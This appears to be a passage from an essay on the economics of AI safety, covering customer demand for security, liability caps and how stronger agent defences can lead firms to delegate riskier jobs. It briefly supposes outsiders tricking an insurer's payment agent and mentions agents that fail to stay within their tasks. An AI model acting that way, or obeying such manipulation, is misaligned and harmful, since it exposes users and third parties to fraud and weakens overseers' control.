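Customers' worries about confidentiality led OpenAI and Anthropic to design monitoring systems that work with zero retention. These systems also protect outsiders, so they may be the best example for optimists who argue that security demand funds real safety. But the customers wanted zero retention, and it was the laboratories that insisted on the monitoring.

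Sceptics reply that buyers' worries draw money towards controls that are easy to see. Suppose a provider has one engineer to spare. A year spent on a dashboard of security settings would win $2 million in sales and prevent little harm. A year spent making agents more honest would prevent $5 million of harm but win only $1 million in sales, because customers would notice only part of the improvement. The provider therefore builds the dashboard, which earns more. This argument is strongest when skilled people are scarce. If the provider can hire a second engineer, the dashboard's profits could pay for the work on honesty, although the provider may choose to spend them on something else.

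A third possibility is that buyers' demand for security matters little compared with capability and price. The chief information officers who switched providers to cut costs are evidence for this, as is Samsung's decision to open outside chatbots to its staff before its safeguards were complete. But this view is hard to reconcile with the spread of zero retention and business contracts, which providers would have had little reason to develop if customers had not asked for them.

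Each view seems right about a different kind of harm. Worried buyers have paid for real protection of stored text, because they bear the loss and can at least check the setting. Diversion is the bigger danger with attacks on agents, where buyers bear much of the loss but cannot easily tell a strong defence from a weak one. Buyers have little reason to pay for preventing misuse by strangers or accidents during training, so that money has to come from providers, governments or donors.

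### Liability

Liability can make a company treat other people's losses as its own. In the insurer's example, the total expected loss before any spending is still $1 million, but the best amount for the insurer to spend depends on how much of that loss it has to cover.

| What the insurer pays for | Expected loss it bears | Its best spending | Total expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own losses | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
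| Its own and half of its customers' | $575,000 | $140,000 | $417,000 |
| Its own and all of its customers' | $750,000 | $174,000 | $365,000 |
| Everyone's | $1,000,000 | $216,000 | $316,000 |

The insurer might realistically pay for only half of its customers' losses if only some of them discover the leak, trace it to the insurer and sue. Making the insurer pay for all of the losses would prevent $135,000 of expected harm at an extra cost of $74,000. The same reasoning applies to a provider whose contracts limit its liability to its fees. If a court or a new law raised that limit, the provider would have more reason to fix the model itself, which it can do more easily than any of its customers can.

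Liability works poorly for very large harms because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a provider with assets of $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but its expected payment is at most $10 million. The threat of lawsuits gives the provider only 2% of the incentive it ought to have. Catastrophic misuse therefore calls for rules that apply before the damage occurs, such as mandatory tests.

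Legal standards can also encourage the wrong safety work. If courts excuse companies that took the usual precautions, a company may buy the same certificate as its competitors instead of testing whether its agent leaks information. Insurance further weakens the incentive to test if careful and careless customers pay the same premium.

### Bolder use under protection

Protection can encourage companies to take more risk. Suppose outsiders trick the insurer's agent into making five false payments a year, each at the agent's limit of $500, for a loss of $2,500. A better model cuts the number to two. The insurer becomes more confident and raises the limit to $2,000. The annual loss then rises to $4,000, even though each payment is less likely to be false.

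In general, if a control removes a share r of the successful attacks, total harm rises once exposure grows by a factor of more than

1 / (1 − r).

Here r is 60%, so the factor is 2.5, and the insurer could have raised the limit to $1,250 without losing more than before.

The higher limit may still be a good decision. If faster payments save the insurer $20,000 a year in staff time, they are worth an extra $1,500 of fraud. The trade is less fair when the benefit and the harm fall on different people. An insurer that lets a more trustworthy agent read medical reports saves staff time, but its customers bear most of the added privacy risk.

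Companies don't always delegate more to agents when they adopt tools for checking them. In VentureBeat's surveys, fewer companies let agents change live systems without review even as more used OpenAI's evaluation tools. But providers sell reliability partly as a reason to delegate more. A version of GPT-6.1 Astra that stayed within its tasks would have been safer at any given job, but customers would probably have given it bigger jobs.
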